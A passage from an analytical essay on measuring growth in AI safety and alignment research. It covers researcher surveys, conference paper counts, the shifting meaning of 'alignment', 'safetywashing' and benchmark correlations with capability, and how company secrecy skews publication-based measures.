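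An interviewer can clear up misunderstandings and ask how someone would answer an objection, which may have more effect than a page of text. Around half of the participants who replied to a follow-up several months later said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These are self-reports with no comparison group, and it can be awkward to tell an interviewer that the conversation made no difference. The same awkwardness may have softened some of the original answers. Someone else also has to decide afterwards which remarks count as the same objection. Field used a language model to do this with 42 of the transcripts, then turned the nine most common objections into statements for respondents to rate in his own survey. Combining the two methods is sensible because interviews are good for finding out what the possible answers are and surveys are better for counting them.

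### Differences in population, date and wording

| Results compared | Population | Date | Wording | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% call Russell's problem very important or more (AI Impacts, 2023); 4% name alignment or control as their top worry (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | Conference and journal authors; a broader group of arXiv authors | Less than a year apart | Rate one problem; name one worry | Wording |
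| 77% say researchers should be concerned; 43% say the risks are overstated (Field) | Same | Same | Statements that lean in opposite directions | Wording |
| Average agreement that the risks are overstated is 1.57 for safety researchers and 3.27 for academics (Field) | Different | Same | Same | Population |
| Company researchers take explosive growth more seriously than academics do (Field and colleagues) | Different | Same | Similar | Population |
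| 49% want more priority for safety in 2016; 68% in both 2019 and 2022 | Similar | Different | Similar | Date |
| 17% agree that scale is enough; the average guess is 47% (NLP Metasurvey) | Same | Same | Own view; guess about colleagues | Wording, by design |
| 17% average probability of catastrophe from misalignment (Saeri and colleagues); 3.4% name existential risk as their top worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Risk specialists; arXiv authors | Over a year apart | A probability; a share of answers | None, because the figures measure different things |
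| 36% find an AI catastrophe plausible this century (NLP Metasurvey, 2022); 77% say researchers should be concerned (Field) | Language researchers; mostly machine learning researchers | Before and after ChatGPT | A claim about the world; a claim about duty | Impossible to separate |

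## What publication counts and surveys leave out

Publication counts and surveys would leave much of this question open even if the classifier were perfect and everyone answered the survey. If researchers begin to call ordinary work on chatbots "alignment", an accurate count of alignment papers will rise even though the work hasn't changed. A count also omits results that companies don't publish, and it can't show why people wrote the papers it includes.

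### How "alignment" came to cover following instructions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 about aligning robots with human values. Six years later, OpenAI titled an early account of InstructGPT "Aligning language models to follow instructions". By October 2023, "alignment" had so many meanings that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compared it to political terms that people can rally around without agreeing on a definition. The meanings they list range from following human conversational norms to preventing a catastrophe in the far future.

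*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines alignment as the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Under this definition, almost every chatbot developer works on alignment, whatever their motives.

Some of the instructions that developers give to human raters are ordinary, sensible rules that someone could write without worrying about powerful machines. Kirk and colleagues quote one set of guidelines under which raters should prefer summaries written in the present tense, and another under which they should favour answers "which make you read less".

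Detailed guidelines also make preference learning harder to distinguish from training on a fixed objective. Kirk and colleagues distinguish projects that let raters judge for themselves from projects that give raters a standard to apply. In one Google chatbot project, for example, the developers based their definition of safety on the company's AI principles. The system still learned from human judgements, but the raters were partly applying rules the company had written in advance. Counting both kinds of project as "human feedback" overstates how far developers have moved away from writing objectives down.

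Other safety terms have changed meaning too. Both conference counts treat "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems whose work is hard to check, as a safety topic. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly use the term for giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and for improving their mathematics.

Changes in terminology make safety look like a more common motive for research than it is. Suppose researchers publish 500 papers a year on getting language models to follow instructions, and the share that use the word "alignment" rises from 5% to 50%. A count of papers containing that word would rise from 25 to 250, even though the research had not changed.

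*Whose Safety?* used a language model to read abstracts, partly because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. A model can distinguish meanings that different, but separating alignment with a user's instructions from alignment with human values is much harder, because one paper can reasonably claim both. A direct way to check whether authors are relabelling their work would be to choose papers by their method instead of their vocabulary, then measure the proportion that use "alignment" each year. If that proportion rises while the methods stay the same, authors are relabelling their work.

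This problem affects surveys less when they quote a fixed text, as AI Impacts did with Russell's argument. AI Impacts also asked a broader question about "AI safety research" and gave a definition and examples, but respondents in 2023 may still have had different work in mind than respondents in 2016 did.

### Safetywashing

Authors have a reason to call their work safety research once the label attracts money or prestige. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They suggest that researchers do this to win grants and companies do it for their public image. They also think people tend to assume that work by well-known safety researchers is safety research.

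Ren and colleagues tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into one capability score. This method weights the tests so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which here was about 71%.

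Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table below, 100% means the two rankings were identical, 0% means they were unrelated, and −100% means one was the reverse of the other. Higher benchmark scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
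| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, as judged by a language model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests despite a trick prompt | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37% |
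| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training. The two tests of alignment with human preferences are among them, because people prefer competent answers. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model. Similarly, when a paper on preference learning reports a higher win rate, the gain may reflect general capability rather than closer alignment.

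The evidence against Chatbot Arena is weaker than Ren and colleagues suggest. They argue that a safety test adds little if its correlation with capability is close to 67.5%, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests. But they compared each safety test with the combined capability score, which is less noisy than any single test. Since that score captures 71% of the variation, a typical capability test should have a correlation with it of about 84% (the square root of 0.71). MT-Bench comes close to that figure, but Chatbot Arena falls well short. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 62% could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

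Ren and colleagues also quote Russell's warning about machines that push neglected variables to extremes, in a list of what they call "dubious" arguments for and against alignment research. Their results have little bearing on this warning, because votes on chatbot answers can't show what a far more capable machine would do with a badly specified objective. Ren and colleagues accept that current alignment tests would miss such a problem.

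Later work supports their general warning about labels. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found something similar, a 77% correlation between models' capability and their scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

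Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much the result can depend on how a test is scored. One benchmark they studied, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The main score had a correlation of 76% with general knowledge, but the ability to recognise safe records had a correlation of only 16%. That second figure had been 85% for the first nine models they tested, which is a good reason not to trust correlations from small samples. The main score is also a poor measure of judgement, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

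*Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly compares academic claims about what AI can do in applied fields with the evidence behind them.

None of these studies shows how many authors have relabelled their work. Ren and colleagues measured benchmarks rather than papers. They left out research on understanding models' internals, the largest safety topic at the main conferences, because it had no established benchmarks. Correlations across different models are also weak evidence about an experiment that makes one model safer without changing its general abilities. Some properties that improve with capability still matter for safety. For example, a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes.

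If authors avoided safety language in the 2010s for fear of losing funding, and now add it to attract funding, the counts will include too few safety papers in the early years and too many in recent years. Both errors make the measured growth too large.

Researchers could test whether safety language has spread faster than safety research by removing the sentences about motivation from a sample of abstracts and asking readers whether the methods and results still address a safety problem. If the number of safety papers falls by more in recent years than in early ones, the language has spread faster. Preprint servers also keep old versions of papers, so researchers could check whether authors added a safety motive after a new grant or conference track appeared.

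### Work outside conference proceedings

The conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. The counts therefore understate the amount of safety research, particularly on newer topics such as AI control.

The effect on growth is harder to predict. If people who used to write about safety on forums start submitting to conferences, the conference count will rise even if nobody new has taken up the subject. A large share of recent papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder, which suggests that this shift isn't the main explanation for the growth, but independent forum writers would have no visible tie either. Searching for earlier preprints and posts by the people who wrote recent conference papers could separate newcomers from those who only changed where they publish.

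Larger databases have gaps too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* draws mainly on OpenAlex, which contained no papers from Anthropic, so the study also includes research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The combined data still lack the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, and include only the earlier version, without citation figures. Anyone who used these data to trace the influence of RLHF would miss one of its most important papers.

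### Company research that stays private

AI companies train the most capable models, so their research priorities matter more than their share of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* estimates that 16% of generative AI papers from five leading companies between January 2020 and March 2025 were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% at six American universities. Both figures allow for papers with authors from several institutions. But the safety and reliability category includes bias and ordinary testing, so the 16% doesn't measure how many company researchers work on the risk of losing control of AI.

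*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the think tank IAPS, uses a narrower definition of safety research, limited to work that makes large-scale misuse or accidents less likely. It covers 61 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list of publications. Finke had a Google language model classify them by title. The share of safety research was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

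These trends are weak evidence about the companies' priorities. A blog post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in a list of papers, and Finke notes that the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, an omission that would lower Anthropic's share. They also objected that companies seldom publish research that improves their best models.

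The second objection is more serious, because it applies to any measure based on published work. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, 20 of them about safety. One year it publishes half of each kind, so safety makes up 10 of its 50 papers, or 20%. The next year it again publishes 10 safety papers but only 10 others, to protect its products. Safety now makes up half of its papers, although its researchers are doing the same work.

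Google DeepMind seems to have become more secretive. The *Financial Times* reported that the company holds back some papers for six months and makes researchers get several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

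If companies mostly hold back work on capabilities, safety's share of their publications will overstate its share of their research. But they may also hold back safety findings that make their products look bad. Finke reports that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. The staff or computing power assigned to safety would be a better measure of a company's safety work, although someone outside the company would need to check how it defines safety.

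But company secrecy can't explain the growth at the main conferences. If the tracker's safety share rose between 2023 and 2025 only because companies withheld papers on other subjects, they would have had to withhold more than 36,000 papers in 2025 that the three conferences would otherwise have accepted. That is about three times as many as the conferences accepted that year.

### Methods that developers use but seldom write about

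Paper counts probably understate how widely developers have used preference learning in recent years, because researchers have turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) while most chatbots are still trained partly on preferences.

Publication counts also understate how widely some safety measures are used. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found only four papers about moderation and filtering among 9,439 papers from the companies and universities it covers, although companies use both widely.

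A more direct measure of preference learning is the number of released models that developers trained with human feedback. Stanford University's AI Index has published such a count, but any count depends on what developers disclose. Suppose developers report using human feedback for six of ten leading models, report not using it for one, and don't say either way for the other three. The true share could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Counting the three unknown cases as "no" would give 60%, and could show a decline in later years just because companies disclosed less.

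Counting models also gives a student's experiment the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Developers often build new models from existing ones, so a model can carry the effects of earlier preference training that its documentation doesn't mention.

Publication counts could be checked against practice by reading the documentation for the most widely used models each year and recording whether developers used human comparisons, AI comparisons, programmed checks or a mixture, with "not stated" as a separate answer. If preference learning remained common in the models while its share of papers fell, the papers would be a poor guide to practice. Even a perfect count would not show why developers chose the technique.

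### Why safety papers increased so quickly in 2024

Safety's share of conference papers rose more between 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May many leading researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Safety research also attracted new funding. Because all this happened within about a year, annual counts of papers can't show which events contributed most to the rise.

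Much of the increase may have followed the wider move to language models after ChatGPT. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers with "language model" as a key phrase rose at least elevenfold between 2022 and 2025. In the tracker, safety papers rose about 15-fold over the same period, from 48 to 744. Elevenfold growth would have brought them to about 525. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different conferences. Researchers could check this explanation by measuring the share of language model papers that are about safety in each year.

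The shift in topics towards attacking and testing language models also suggests that most new authors weren't responding directly to Russell. This isn't conclusive, because someone who accepted his argument might decide that studying today's models was most useful.

Russell's argument could also have had a large effect without persuading many authors. It might have convinced a few people who then founded research groups, gave out grants or developed new training methods, and others could have joined them for more practical reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* claims that ideas about existential risk shaped company research and later spread to universities through centres such as Russell's at Berkeley. That claim is plausible, but the paper's counts don't test it.

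Counting all the growth as a response to the argument would therefore overstate how many researchers it persuaded. But relying only on what researchers say persuaded them could miss some of its influence, because they may not know why a funder or supervisor chose their topic.

Monthly preprint dates could help a little by showing whether the increase began before the public letters of 2023. But papers take different amounts of time to write, so the effects of events a few months apart would overlap. Researchers could also survey people publishing their first safety paper about what led them to the subject, although some might prefer to mention an argument that persuaded them rather than a grant they received.

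It would be better to measure beliefs before people change their research. AI Impacts asked hundreds of researchers about Russell's argument in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If it kept a confidential record linking answers to names, and the respondents agreed, it could check whether those who found the problem important were more likely to have started publishing safety papers by 2025. A clear difference would suggest that belief in the argument contributed to the growth in safety papers, especially if the difference remained among researchers who already worked on language models. Finding no difference would make other explanations for the growth much more plausible.
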